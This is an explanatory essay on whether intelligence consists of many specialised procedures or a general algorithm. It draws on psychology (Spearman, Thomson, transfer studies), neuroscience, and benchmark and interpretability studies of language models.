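# Is intelligence a patchwork of specialised algorithms? The view and the reasoning gaps of language models

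## The patchwork view, its rivals and how a language model reasons

*Surprising LLM reasoning failures make me think we still need qualitative breakthroughs* (Kaj Sotala, 2025) describes a language model that tried to solve a three-by-three sliding puzzle. In the moves it wrote out, one piece vanished from the board and later came back. Language models are programs that learn from very large amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, and the best of them also write software and prove theorems. Why would a system that can do those things lose a piece in such a small puzzle?

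One answer comes from the patchwork view, an old position in psychology and artificial intelligence. It holds that general reasoning consists of many specialised procedures and some means of choosing and combining them. Its opponents hold that a generally intelligent mind contains a general algorithm, a single procedure that works unchanged across many kinds of problem. If the patchwork view is right, the vanishing piece may be due only to a missing procedure, which more training can supply unless the system's design rules it out. If intelligence needs a general algorithm and language models lack one, engineers could keep repairing such failures one at a time without ever eliminating them all.

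### Three claims with similar names

People who call the mind modular, or a bag of tricks, may mean quite different things, and evidence for one of these claims is often not evidence for another.

Some people who call intelligence a patchwork mean that the mind consists of innate modules. In *The Modularity of Mind* (1983), the philosopher Jerry Fodor argued that perception and language run on "input systems", inborn processors that each handle one kind of input, work fast and automatically, and cannot use information held elsewhere in the mind. The usual example is the Müller-Lyer illusion, in which two lines of equal length, with arrowheads pointing outward on one and inward on the other, still look unequal to someone who has just measured them. Fodor held that reasoning itself is not modular, because deciding what to believe can draw on anything a person knows (a fact of botany might settle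 a question in astronomy). He was pessimistic about whether psychology could explain reasoning at all. Evolutionary psychologists, including Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, proposed "massive modularity", the thesis that reasoning too consists largely of evolved modules, such as one for detecting people who take a benefit without meeting the conditions for it. Fodor later wrote a book arguing against this thesis.

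Others claim that one general learner, with little built in, acquires many specialised procedures through practice. This is the form of the patchwork view that matters for language models. The same training method produces nearly everything such a model can do, so the view doesn't require engineers to have written the modules in advance. What the training method builds is still an open question. The learner's generality doesn't settle it, because a general process can produce something specialised, as natural selection did with the eye.

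The rival claim is that an intelligent system reasons by running one general procedure. Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1962 that a problem solver should be "a single personality, wandering over a goal net". Push Singh (2003), in *Examining the Society of Mind*, quotes the line as a fair summary of what most of the field then believed.

### Minsky's robot and Kilov's experts

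Marvin Minsky came to reject Newell's picture after trying to build a robot. In the late 1960s, Minsky, Seymour Papert and their students at MIT gave a machine a camera and a mechanical hand and programmed it to copy structures made of children's blocks. The work took several years and hundreds of small programs, such as Move, See and Grasp. Singh recounts that no single method worked well on its own. The robot could rarely make out a block's shape from the camera image alone, so it also needed knowledge about which objects were likely to be there.

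Minsky's book *The Society of Mind* (1986) turned this experience into a theory. It describes the mind as made of "agents", each unintelligent and about as complex as a subroutine. Agents combine into "agencies" that can do what no single agent can. Several mechanisms select which agents act. A K-line, for instance, is an agent that switches on other agents that worked together on an earlier problem, so that a person facing a similar problem starts from the old solution and some memory of the false starts. Censors and suppressors block methods that have failed before. In *Intelligence and Resourcefulness*, a section near the end of the book, Minsky argues that "there is no trick" that makes people intelligent. Intelligence comes from having many imperfect methods, so that when one fails another is available. His list of these resources includes both inborn ones (machinery that evolved in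 fish and reptiles) and learned ones (language, culture, the many ways a person learns to reach the same goal), so he held a version of both claims about specialised procedures.

The robot is at most suggestive evidence for the patchwork view. It showed that each method available in the 1960s was too weak to see a tower of blocks, but a better single method may not have been discovered yet. Neural networks now recognise objects very well, but whether such a network is one method or thousands is the question in dispute. Singh adds that few people had tried to implement much of the theory, partly because Minsky presented it in fragments.

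In *Emergence is Overrated*, Daniel Kilov (2026) makes a more recent argument based on human expertise. He is answering David Krakauer, John Krakauer and Melanie Mitchell, who hold that real intelligence does "more with less", as when a physicist applies one idea, the inverse square law, to gravity, electric charge and sound. They contrast this with "vast assemblages of diverse calculators", which is roughly what they take language models to be. Kilov replies that most human skill resembles such an assemblage. Chess masters remember positions from real games far better than novices do, but lose most of that advantage when the pieces are placed at random. Expert bridge players had more trouble than beginners adapting to arbitrary rule changes. Radiologists were no better than anyone else at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. In one set of chess studies, experts who had solved four puzzles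 with the same motif used it again on a fifth and missed a better solution that weaker players found.

Kilov also relies on a 1980 experiment by Mary Gick and Keith Holyoak. Participants had to work out how to destroy a tumour with rays without burning the healthy tissue around it. The solution is to aim many weak rays from different directions so they meet at the tumour. Some participants had already read a story about a general who takes a fortress by sending small groups of soldiers down many mined roads at once. When participants read the story as part of a memory task and weren't told it was relevant, only 3 of 15 found the solution. When the experimenters told people to use the story as a hint, everyone solved the problem in one version of the experiment, and 76% gave complete or partial solutions in another.

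Kilov concludes from this that a system made of millions of narrow experts, an "archipelago" with no unifying principles, would count as generally intelligent, because otherwise most human achievement wouldn't count as general intelligence either. This is a decent argument for judging people and machines by the same standard, but it doesn't show that people lack a general algorithm. The fortress experiment arguably suggests that they do have one, since most people could map soldiers onto rays once they had the hint, and a stored routine for capturing fortresses wouldn't do that. Kilov grants that genuine transfer across subjects happens but thinks it is rare. The archipelago is also a more extreme picture than Minsky's, since Kilov says little about how the system would find the right expert for a new problem.

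### How a language model produces an answer

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each one as a long list of numbers. Almost all current models use a neural network design called the transformer, a stack of layers that is often several dozen deep. In each layer, a mechanism called attention copies information between positions in the text, so that the numbers for "it" can include information about the noun "it" refers to. A block of artificial neurons then changes the numbers at each position separately. After the last layer, the network gives a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and starts again from the first layer.

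One such run, from the bottom layer to the top, is called a forward pass and produces one token. The number of layers is fixed, so the model goes through the same number of steps to produce the token after "2 + 2 =" as the token after a hard question about prime numbers.

Models get around this with chain of thought, which is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer and can read back. A model that must give 17 × 24 immediately can do very little computation first. If it first writes that 17 × 20 is 340 and that 17 × 4 is 68, it runs many more forward passes before it writes 408, and the later passes can use the results of the earlier ones.

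The layers' behaviour depends on the weights, billions of numbers set during training. In the first and longest stage, the model predicts the next token in a large body of text, and after each batch of predictions an algorithm called gradient descent adjusts the weights to make the correct tokens slightly more probable. Fine-tuning continues the training on a smaller, chosen set of examples, such as a few thousand solved puzzles. In reinforcement learning, the model produces attempts, a checking program or a judge scores them, and training makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Current "reasoning models" produce long chains of thought largely because of reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a computer can check. The weights normally stay fixed after training, so anything a model picks up during a conversation has to come from the text it is processing.

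To find out which procedure a model uses, researchers change its activations, the numbers the network computes for a particular input. They may ablate a component, which means overwriting its output with zero or an average value, and see which answers go wrong. Patching is more precise. A researcher runs the model on "3 + 5 =" and on "3 + 4 =", then copies one component's activation from the second run into the first. If the answer changes from 8 to 7, the component carried the difference between the two problems. Researchers repeat such trials to identify a circuit, the part of the network that causally produces its behaviour on a given task. Ablation can miss an important component, because some networks have spare components that take over when a researcher ablates the main one. People also recognise simple rules more easily than intricate structures, so known circuits may well make models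 look simpler than they are.

### The heuristics hypothesis

The heuristics hypothesis, which appeared in 2024, is a version of the patchwork view for neural networks. A heuristic is generally a simple rule that helps on a limited range of inputs. Here it means a small function inside the network. One heuristic might add to the feature for "dog" when the features for a dog's ears and snout are both active, and another might look up "Paris" when the question is where the Eiffel Tower stands. Each layer holds many such rules, and later layers work on the outputs of earlier ones. The descriptive part of the hypothesis is that a bag of heuristics is a good model of what networks compute. The bolder part is that learning more heuristics and more ways to combine them is enough to produce far more powerful systems.

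Under the hypothesis, a model may still plan or keep an internal map of the world, but both the planning and the map consist of heuristics. Networks would succeed on new inputs by combining learned rules in ways that never occurred in training. The hypothesis's proponent guessed that one forward pass might involve between a thousand and a million heuristics. Some of the best evidence comes from arithmetic, where researchers found that several language models add numbers using a collection of rough rules rather than a single tidy method.

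### A general algorithm on top

Thane Ruthenis (2023), in *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, defends the general algorithm while accepting that heuristics exist. On this account, a mind has a world model (an internal description of what exists and how it behaves), a stock of heuristics, and an algorithm that works on both. The algorithm retrieves information relevant to the current goal from the world model, generates new heuristics for unfamiliar situations without much trial and error, and determines when an old heuristic is good enough. Ruthenis thinks a system either has this algorithm or lacks it, and compares it to Turing-completeness, the ability to carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Quite simple machines are Turing-complete, and a machine that narrowly misses being so is qualitatively weaker.

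One argument for such an algorithm, from Ruthenis, is that people with pen and paper seem able to model anything from chess strategy to quantum mechanics, although the rules at one level of description look nothing like the rules at the next. Another is that any agent would need one, because the world is too large to fit in its head and it cannot know in advance what the next set of regularities will be like. A fixed stock of concepts would eventually prove inadequate.

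In the discussion under the post, a commenter asked what Ruthenis would expect to see if no such threshold existed. Ruthenis answered that people would generalise worse, and that animals would often succeed by plans no human could understand, such as an octopus benefiting from a sequence of actions that biologists had no way of explaining. The commenter countered that logic, planning, strategic games and language understanding each once seemed to need a core of generality, but each was later broken down into parts like any other technology. The octopus argument looks weak, because people would probably take a process beyond all human concepts for noise, or for something biologists hadn't studied yet. The commenter's track record is better evidence, though Ruthenis can accept all of it, because the disagreement is about problems that nobody prepared for.

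Ruthenis explains how language models reason with a simple example. Given the lines "vulpnftj = -1" and "3 + vulpnftj =", a model answers 2, although the made-up word is very unlikely to have been used as a variable in its training data. Ruthenis supposes that the model has a stored module for variables, with blanks for a name and a value, with modules for solving equations above it and a module for general mathematical reasoning above those. On this account, the model can adapt to the new word, but only in ways it learned in training. In a later passage, quoted by Sotala, Ruthenis says that people build a detailed model of the actual problem from the bottom up, whereas a language model retrieves the nearest template and fills in the details, like someone covering an irregular shape with ready-made cut-outs instead of colouring it in with a pencil.

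This brings the two sides closer than they sound. Ruthenis grants that with enough templates the second method would reach the same reliability, and objects that the cost of getting there is ruinous. Part of the quarrel, then, is about price. (François Chollet's definition of intelligence, as efficiency in acquiring new skills, puts the weight in the same place.)

The account has also led to forecasts. In *A Bear Case* (2025), Ruthenis described language models as competent at a scattered set of problems and others very close to them, and expected gains from reinforcement learning not to transfer much beyond subjects where answers are easy to verify. Ruthenis also thought that longer chains of thought would probably not solve mathematics, and that the rest of the forecast might be wrong if they did. AI systems haven't solved mathematics, but they have since settled problems that mathematicians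 had left open for decades. Those proofs are hard to reconcile with Ruthenis's description unless "very close" covers an enormous range of problems. They don't contradict the forecast about subjects where answers are hard to verify, because a computer can check a proof.

### What would make the patchwork view testable

The heuristics hypothesis has a serious weakness, which its proponent conceded from the start. Any computation can be described as a bag of heuristics if the bag is large enough. For example, a table with a million entries gives the sum of any two numbers from 0 to 999. The method children learn at school is also a list of rules, 200 of them (one for each pair of digits, with and without a carry), plus an instruction to move one column to the left. Both count as bags of heuristics, but the table cannot add four-digit numbers, whereas the school method works on numbers of any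 length. A test of length generalisation, which is success on inputs longer than those seen in training, can therefore distinguish them.

Even finding a perfect circuit for column addition in a model wouldn't settle the larger dispute, because column addition is itself a specialised procedure, of no use in chess. Finding that a model adds with rough rules wouldn't settle it either, because a general algorithm elsewhere in the network could be using those rules. The proponent falls back on the claim that people will be able to understand the heuristics in a network, which researchers could at least show to be false if it is wrong. Three other kinds of observation bear more directly on reasoning.

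One test of the patchwork view is whether different tasks reuse the same components. If ablating a component impaired both addition and date calculations but not logic puzzles or chess, that would fit a patchwork with shared parts. If the same ablation impaired every kind of reasoning but left stored facts intact, a general algorithm would be the better guess.

Success on new combinations is weaker evidence than people often suppose. A model that has practised two skills separately, and can then use one on the output of the other, has more than a list of memorised answers. But both a general algorithm and a patchwork with a good way to combine its parts would pass this test. Failure is more informative, since it suggests that the model has the parts but lacks a way to combine them.

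Uneven failure is only moderate evidence for the patchwork view. A patchwork should solve some problems and fail on similar ones that any person would find equally easy, while a general algorithm's performance should decline more smoothly as problems grow larger. But Ruthenis allows for a general algorithm that is still new and weak, with little computation available and heuristics that often override it, and such a system would also fail unevenly. So would Kilov's bridge players. The evidence is stronger when someone has also found the separate circuits.

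### Four kinds of failure

A wrong answer can come about in at least four ways, and they call for different repairs.

An expressive limit is a task that no setting of a network's weights can perform, under stated assumptions. The textbook example is a network with a single artificial neuron, which outputs "yes" when *w₁x₁ + w₂x₂* exceeds a threshold *t*. It cannot learn to output "yes" only when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. Outputting "no" when both inputs are 0 requires *t* ≥ 0. Outputting "yes" when either input alone is 1 requires *w₁ > t* and *w₂ > t*. But then *w₁ + w₂* is greater than 2*t*, which is at least *t*, so the neuron also outputs "yes" when both inputs are 1. Training cannot fix this, but an extra layer of neurons can, which is why the stated assumptions matter so much in such proofs.

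A learning failure occurs when some setting of the weights would perform a task but training does not find that setting. One example is deciding whether a string of several dozen bits has an odd number of ones at certain fixed positions, which the network has to discover from examples. An engineer who knows the positions can write down weights for a small network that answers perfectly, but gradient descent from a random start typically does no better than guessing. Learning failures also include cases where a model lacks a procedure because its training data never required it, and these are by far the easiest to fix.

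In a selection failure, the model has a suitable procedure but does not apply it to the problem. Sotala's sliding puzzle is a clear example. When Sotala asked the same model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, how to find the shortest solution to such a puzzle in general, it named an appropriate algorithm, although the question gave no information about method. Sotala then supplied the actual board, and the model wrote and ran a program that found the correct answer, 15 moves. Gick and Holyoak's participants, who had read about the fortress but did not think of it, failed in much the same way.

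An execution error is a slip in carrying out the right procedure. Someone who adds 4,786 and 2,547 by columns and forgets one carry may write 7,233 instead of 7,333. Such errors vary from one attempt to the next, and longer procedures give more chances to make them. If a system gets each step right 99% of the time and its slips are independent, it will finish a hundred steps without a mistake only about 37% of the time. Checking the work helps, and so does having a computer program carry out the steps.

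Real failures can combine these kinds. On the sliding puzzle, the model moved pieces around in text instead of using the search algorithm, which was a selection failure. It then lost track of where the pieces were.

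## Correlated scores and separate circuits in people and models

Psychologists were arguing about whether people have one general ability long before there were computers to compare them with. The argument began with school marks. In 1904 the English psychologist Charles Spearman, in *General Intelligence*, reported that children who ranked high in one subject tended to rank high in the others. In one school, rank in classics had a correlation of 0.83 with rank in French, 0.70 with mathematics and 0.66 with the ability to tell musical notes apart. (A correlation runs from −1 to 1. At 0, one score is no guide to the other, and at 1 the two rise together in a perfectly straight line.)

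Spearman inferred that every mental test draws on a general factor, now known as *g*, and on abilities specific to that test. If tests share only *g*, two tests that correlate with it at *a* and *b* should correlate with each other at *a* × *b*. The ratio of their correlations with any third test should then be *a*/*b*. In Spearman's data, the ratio for classics and French stays between 1.02 and 1.16 across the four remaining measures, which is fairly constant for a sample of a few dozen children.

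The correlations have since held up in many populations. Krakauer (2026) recounts in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that a single component typically accounts for 40 to 60% of the variation in people's test scores, and that *g* scores from quite different sets of tests correlate with each other above 0.95. Krakauer separates this statistical pattern from the claim that *g* is something in the head, such as mental energy or neural efficiency, that causes the correlations. Only the second claim would give much support to the view that people reason with a general algorithm.

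### A general factor without a general process

Godfrey Thomson (1916), in *A Hierarchy without a General Factor*, showed that Spearman's pattern doesn't require a general factor. He imagined tests that overlapped in groups, with no ingredient common to all, and worked out how their scores would correlate. For one set of ten tests, the correlations differed by only 0.016 on average from those of a set with a general factor. A psychologist would have had to test more than a thousand people to measure real correlations that precisely.

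Thomson later put the argument in a simpler form. Suppose the mind contains *N* small processes, and people differ in how well each one works, by the same amount for each (a variance of 1) and independently of the rest. A test score is the sum over the processes that the test uses. If one test draws a fraction *p* of the processes at random, its scores have a variance of *pN*. Another test draws a fraction *q*, so its variance is *qN*. The two tests will share about *pqN* processes, and only these make the scores rise and fall together, so *pqN* is also their covariance. Dividing the covariance by the square root of the product of the variances gives the correlation:

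*pqN* / √(*pN* × *qN*) = √(*pq*)

If there are 1,000 processes, a test that uses 400 of them and a test that uses 900 will share about 360. The correlation between their scores is 360/√(400 × 900) = 360/600 = 0.6.

√(*pq*) equals √*p* × √*q*, which is exactly the form of Spearman's *a* × *b*, so the constant ratios follow. Yet there may be no process that every test uses. If ten tests each draw 400 of the 1,000 processes, every pair correlates at about 0.4, but the expected number of processes common to all ten is 1,000 × 0.4¹⁰, or about 0.1.

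The total of Thomson's 1,000 processes can be treated as *g*, but it is a summary, much as national income is a summary of many sales, and nothing in the head has to compute it. A test that uses a fraction *p* of the processes correlates with this total at √*p*, and among people with the same total the tests no longer correlate. One can therefore object that Thomson has only hidden *g*. *A gaggle of g's*, a critical history of the dispute, treats the model as a restatement of Spearman's, and as algebra that seems right. Bartholomew, Deary and Lawn (2009) revived the model for modern data in *A New Lease of Life for Thomson's Bonds Model of Intelligence*. A follow-up, *Measuring mental capacity*, concludes that the two models are statistically indistinguishable although they imply radically different pictures of the brain. So a common factor in test scores is not evidence for or against a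 common algorithm.

Thomson never meant the independent processes as a literal account of the mind, and the simple version has an obvious weakness, because it adds processes together and so lets a strong one always make up for a weak one. In Kristóf Kovacs and Andrew Conway's process overlap theory (2016), by contrast, a test item needs several kinds of process at once, and a failure in any of them can lead to a wrong answer. Suppose a visual puzzle needs attention and spatial skill, and a person's chances of managing each are 0.9 and 0.8. The chance of solving the puzzle is about 0.72. If the chance for attention drops to 0.5, the chance of solving the puzzle can't exceed 0.5, however good the person's spatial skill is.

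Kovacs and Conway also don't assume that tests draw on processes evenly. In their account, most tests use executive processes, which hold a goal in mind and direct attention, while only some use spatial or verbal processes. *g* then mainly reflects the executive processes, although it still summarises several things. This makes intelligence a patchwork in which a few parts are used nearly everywhere. A defender of the general algorithm could also draw on this account, because a process that tracks goals and directs attention looks a good deal like part of what Ruthenis describes.

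### Whether practice spreads

If people solved unrelated problems with one procedure that improved with practice, then practising one kind of problem should help with the others. In classic experiments published in 1901, Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had people practise a narrow judgement, such as estimating the areas of paper rectangles, and then tested them on larger areas or other shapes. Some of the improvement carried over, but the gains were irregular and usually much smaller than on the practised task, even when the two tasks looked nearly identical. Thorndike later argued that practice transfers between two tasks only to the extent that they share elements, which is close to Thomson's view.

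Researchers later tested for far transfer, meaning improvement on tasks that have little in common with the practised one. Monica Melby-Lervåg, Thomas Redick and Charles Hulme (2016) pooled 145 comparisons from 87 publications on working memory training, in which people practise holding and updating information in mind. Trainees improved on similar memory tasks but showed no convincing gain in reasoning, reading comprehension or arithmetic over control groups that had spent the time on another activity. Giovanni Sala and colleagues (2019) combined earlier meta-analyses of several kinds of training, including music and video games, and estimated that the average far-transfer effect was about zero after accounting for placebo effects and unpublished failures.

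School is a partial exception. Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob (2018) estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by roughly one to five points. But schools teach many things at once, so Thomson would have expected a broad gain too.

All this counts fairly heavily against the idea that the mind has a general reasoning skill which any hard exercise will strengthen. It counts for much less against a general algorithm that adults already have and cannot improve, in the way that playing chess on a laptop does nothing for its processor. Nor do the training studies explain how Gick and Holyoak's participants could use the fortress story once they had the hint. (Whether training on one skill spreads to others in a language model is a separate question, which researchers can study under much tighter control.)

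### Networks in the brain

Neuroscientists can look for shared machinery more directly by studying brain scans and injuries. They distinguish several networks that respond to different kinds of thinking. A language network, on the left side in most people, handles words and sentence structure. A theory of mind network responds when people think about what someone else believes or feels, and an intuitive physics network responds when they judge, for example, which way a tower of blocks will fall. Mathematics, logic and computer code engage the multiple demand network, in the frontal and parietal lobes.

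Language and arithmetic are an especially clear example of separable abilities. *Are Linguistic and Arithmetic Circuits Dissociated in LLMs?* (Kisako, Kuribayashi and Sasano, 2026) reviews the human evidence, including a 2005 study by Rosemary Varley and colleagues of patients who had lost most of their grammar to brain damage. These patients could still do sums with nested brackets, even though nested brackets closely resemble nested clauses. But a 2018 experiment by Tomoya Nakai and Kazuo Okanoya suggests some overlap, since it found that the structure of an arithmetic expression could prime the processing of a sentence with a matching structure.

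The brain's multiple demand network complicates the patchwork view because it responds to difficult tasks of many kinds. In 2010, Alexandra Woolgar and colleagues found that the amount of damage within this network predicted how much fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems) patients had lost, whereas damage elsewhere did not. If any part of the brain runs a general algorithm, this network is the obvious candidate, but it could equally carry out Kovacs and Conway's executive processes. The human evidence therefore shows specialised networks and one fairly general network, which nobody has yet described in enough detail to say whether it runs one procedure or many.

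### One dominant factor in benchmark scores

The same statistics work on language models, with models in place of people and benchmarks (standard sets of test questions) in place of mental tests. Analysts usually compute the first principal component, the weighted sum of scores that captures the most variation between models. For example, if 12 benchmarks all correlated with one another at 0.79, the first component would capture (1 + 11 × 0.79)/12 of the variance, or about 81%.

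In most analyses of language models, the first component accounts for a share of the variance in benchmark scores well above the range found in human test scores. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) analysed a leaderboard as it stood on 6 July 2026, using 96 model configurations (a model at a particular reasoning setting) with scores on each of 12 benchmarks. The average correlation between benchmarks was 0.79, and the first component accounted for 79.4% of the variance. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) puts the share at 75% for 156 models and ten benchmarks, and Krakauer got 90% for 19 models and five older benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (late 2025) found only about half, perhaps because Epoch's benchmarks are more varied and it had to estimate many missing scores.

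Benchmark scores are correlated partly because newer models are better than older ones at nearly everything. A sample that spans several years will therefore show high correlations whatever goes on inside the models. When Krakauer subtracted the time trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. Zhu measured the first factor's share of the variance that benchmarks have in common. Removing the effect of release dates lowered it from 74.5% to 59.6%, although the uncertainty was so wide that the true drop could be zero or more than 30 points. A large general factor remained in both analyses.

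Many of the models in these samples are also related to one another, a problem psychologists do not usually face. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied more than 4,000 openly available models and noted that many are adapted or merged versions of a few originals. Treating them as independent is like studying human intelligence in several very large families. Of the six structures they compared, the one that best predicted held-out answers combined a general factor with a separate factor for each benchmark.

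So the general factor doesn't explain everything, but it is hard to say how much it leaves out. Zhu notes that earlier studies reported anything from one factor to eight, partly because they used different rules for deciding how many to count. Zhu therefore also tried to predict scores on benchmarks of paid professional work from scores on the other benchmarks. A plain average explained 77% of the variation. Three factors explained 81%, but this improvement disappeared with a different family of prediction methods.

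Krakauer argues that there is specialisation beneath the general factor, because most of the correlations turn negative when the first component is removed. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the five benchmarks contributed almost equally to that component. Removing it therefore leaves roughly each model's deviations from its own average. Those deviations must sum to roughly zero, which forces their average correlation to about −1/4, and Krakauer's average was −0.24. The correlations that stayed positive, between competition mathematics and graduate-level science and between school arithmetic and writing short programs, are more informative.

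Epoch AI found a smaller second component, which it called "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Models with high scores were good at tasks such as operating a computer, and relatively weak at vision and very hard mathematics. Epoch AI then considered whether the general dimension is "deep" or "contingent". If it is deep, a single underlying ability governs performance everywhere, and all a developer can do is raise it. If it is contingent, many unrelated abilities rise together because customers want all of them and developers pay for the training data. Epoch AI leans slightly towards the contingent explanation, because Anthropic concentrated on coding agents and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics as a by-product.

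This is the dispute between Spearman and Thomson again, but it is harder to resolve for language models. Thomson's processes vary independently from person to person, whereas a bigger training budget improves thousands of a model's procedures at once, so even tests with no procedure in common would correlate. Benchmark scores therefore cannot settle the question, and researchers have to look inside the models.

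### Neurons for four kinds of task

In the broadest attempt so far, *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, Han, Andreas and colleagues at MIT (2026) asked whether tasks that use the same network in the human brain also use the same neurons in a language model. They ran 46 tasks on six models from four families, with between 24 and 123 billion weights. The tasks covered four domains, each corresponding to a brain network: 8 in language (the language network), 20 in arithmetic, logic and code, grouped as formal reasoning (the multiple demand network), 9 in physical reasoning (the intuitive physics network) and 9 in social reasoning (the theory of mind network).

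Each task consists of pairs of nearly identical questions with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, or "Ali just won the competition" and "Ali just lost the competition", followed by a question about how Ali feels. Replacing neurons one at a time would take too long in models with one to two and a half million of them, so the researchers used attribution patching, which estimates all the effects together. A neuron's score is the difference between its activations on the two questions, multiplied by how sensitive the answer is to that neuron. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 2.0 after "The keys on the table" and 0.5 after "The key on the table". If each extra unit of activation raises the model's preference for "are" by 0.3, the neuron scores 1.5 × 0.3 = 0.45. A neuron that responds to the plural but does not affect the verb scores zero.

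For every task, Han and colleagues kept the top 0.1% of neurons, between 1,311 and 2,523 depending on the model. They then measured overlap as the number of neurons two tasks share, divided by the number that appear in either set. Overlap averaged 12.9% between tasks in the same domain and 3.0% between tasks in different domains, and it was higher within domains in all six models. When a clustering program sorted the tasks by overlap alone, its groups nearly matched the four domains.

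They also tested whether these neurons affect accuracy. They took the top neurons for one task and, while the model worked on another task, replaced their activations with the values they would have had on the paired question. Accuracy fell by 25.9 points when the two tasks came from the same domain and by 2.5 points when they didn't. (A supplementary table, averaged model by model, gives 23.5 and 2.7.) Language was the most separate domain, since replacing its neurons' activations lowered accuracy by 20.4 points on other language tasks and by less than half a point on the rest. Social reasoning was the least convincing case, since accuracy fell by 7.9 points within the domain and 2.0 points outside it, a difference that was not statistically significant.

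The neurons might simply reflect subject matter. Physical questions mention candles and ponds, while social questions mention people and feelings, so any system that represents topics might separate them. As a control, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, a small model from 2019 that copes with the language tasks but fails the reasoning ones, mostly giving the same answer to both questions in a pair. GPT-2 separated language from the three kinds of reasoning but didn't separate those three from each other. Measures of how similar the questions are in wording or meaning also recovered the four domains much less well than the neurons in the main experiment did. These results make a pure topic effect unlikely, but the GPT-2 control doesn't completely rule it out, because a large model represents topics more richly than GPT-2 does.

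Han and colleagues suggest that training separates the domains because sharing neurons would cause interference. A single paragraph of a detective novel may call for deduction, guesses about motive and some physics. If the same neurons did all three, the computations could garble one another, and an adjustment that improved one during training could damage another. One proposed reason for specialisation in brains is that quiet neurons use less energy, but nothing in a language model's training rewards having fewer active neurons.

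The match with the brain is looser than the paper's title suggests. Nobody has scanned people doing many of these tasks, and the researchers assigned the tasks to brain networks based on what neuroscientists know about each network in general. The multiple demand network also fits poorly. In people it responds to many kinds of hard problems, so it looks like a candidate for a general mechanism, but its supposed counterpart in the models had little effect outside mathematics, logic and code.

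### What the top 0.1% can miss

With about 2,000 neurons per task, an overlap of 12.9% means two tasks share roughly 460 neurons, and 3.0% means they share about 115. Two random sets of that size would share two. So even tasks from different domains share dozens of times more top neurons than chance would produce. Some of these neurons may only make the output follow the requested format, but the tasks' circuits are far from completely separate.

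It also shrinks as the sets grow. Han and colleagues repeated the overlap measurements at other thresholds for all six models, but repeated the ablations only for Qwen2.5-32B. The column for random sets below is calculated from the set sizes.

| Neurons kept per task | Overlap, same domain | Overlap, different domains | Overlap, random sets | Accuracy lost, same domain | Accuracy lost, different domains |
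|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 0.03% | 15.0 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 0.05% | 18.3 points | 2.0 points |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 0.5% | 29.0 points | 6.2 points |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 2.6% | 43.0 points | 16.6 points |

At 5% the overlap is only 1.4 times as high within domains as across them. Han and colleagues reply that larger sets overlap more by chance alone, and that the extra neurons are weaker and less specialised. Both points are true, but chance accounts for only 2.6 points of the 10.2% overlap between domains, and a loss of 16.6 points on unrelated tasks is substantial. Each domain probably has a small specialised core but also relies on neurons that are shared much more widely.

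The headline figures also make a task's dependence on its core look clearer than it is, because giving a neuron its value from the paired question feeds the model misleading information and pushes it towards the wrong answer. When the researchers instead overwrote the same neurons in Qwen2.5-32B with average values, accuracy within a domain fell by 8.0 points for formal reasoning, 6.2 for language and less than 2 for physical and social reasoning. Accuracy across domains fell even less, so the neurons still mattered more within their own domain. But the model kept most of its ability, either because other neurons carry it or because spare ones take over.

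A more serious limitation is that attribution patching gives a nonzero score only to neurons whose activations differ between two versions of a question. Some neurons might detect that there is a problem to solve, or track which step comes next. They would activate identically for 86 + 15 and 86 + 16, so they would score zero however much the answer depended on them. The main ablation would miss them too, because it would replace their activations with identical values. These methods are therefore very unlikely to find a general algorithm that works the same way on every problem.

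The study also covers only the neurons in each layer, and only at the last position before the answer. It doesn't analyse attention, which might well determine which procedure receives which information. Every answer comes from a single forward pass. If today's reasoning models have anything like a general procedure, much of it may be in their chains of thought, where they can propose a step, check it and go back.

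The previous section suggested testing the dispute directly by looking for components whose removal harms every kind of reasoning but leaves stored facts intact. Han and colleagues map where the neurons shared between domains are, but their ablations always begin with the neurons for one task or one domain. Removing only the shared neurons would be a natural next experiment.

### Language, arithmetic and the same procedure in two places

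Suppose the separation were perfect. It still wouldn't follow that the domains use different algorithms. Two pocket calculators of the same model share no parts but run the same program, and a network could likewise learn one procedure twice, in different neurons, because it met the procedure in two kinds of text. Shared neurons don't guarantee a shared algorithm either, since two quite different procedures can pass their results through the same output. (In the case of addition, researchers have found models reusing one circuit for several tasks, which is better evidence of a common part than overlap alone.)

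Kisako and colleagues tested more directly how well the circuit for one task performs another. They studied five smaller models, with up to 8 billion weights, and examined connections between components rather than individual neurons. For each of ten tasks, they selected the most important 2.5% of connections. They then ran the model on a different task with only those connections working normally, while all the others carried signals from a question with a different answer. A score of 1 means the circuit restores the full model's preference for the right answer, and 0 means it restores none of it.

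In Qwen3-8B, the circuit for sums written in numerals scored 0.60 on its own task and 0.53 on the same sums written in words, where the circuit extracted from the word version scored 0.57. The numeral circuit scored −0.01 on matching verbs to subjects. The circuit for spelling out an expression, such as turning 2 * 1 + 3 into words, was largely different from the one for calculating it, although the input was the same. The circuits depended more on the task than on how the question looked, which is further evidence against the topic explanation.

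Kisako and colleagues conclude that the circuits for language and arithmetic are largely dissociated. Arithmetic circuits were almost useless for grammar and vocabulary, but the circuits for those language tasks scored between 0.23 and 0.29 on sums written in numerals, around 40 to 50% of the arithmetic circuit's score. Perhaps arithmetic questions require some of the machinery for reading text, while grammar doesn't require the machinery for sums. The researchers warn that low overlap doesn't necessarily mean the mechanisms are independent, because a small number of shared connections can contribute a lot to performance.

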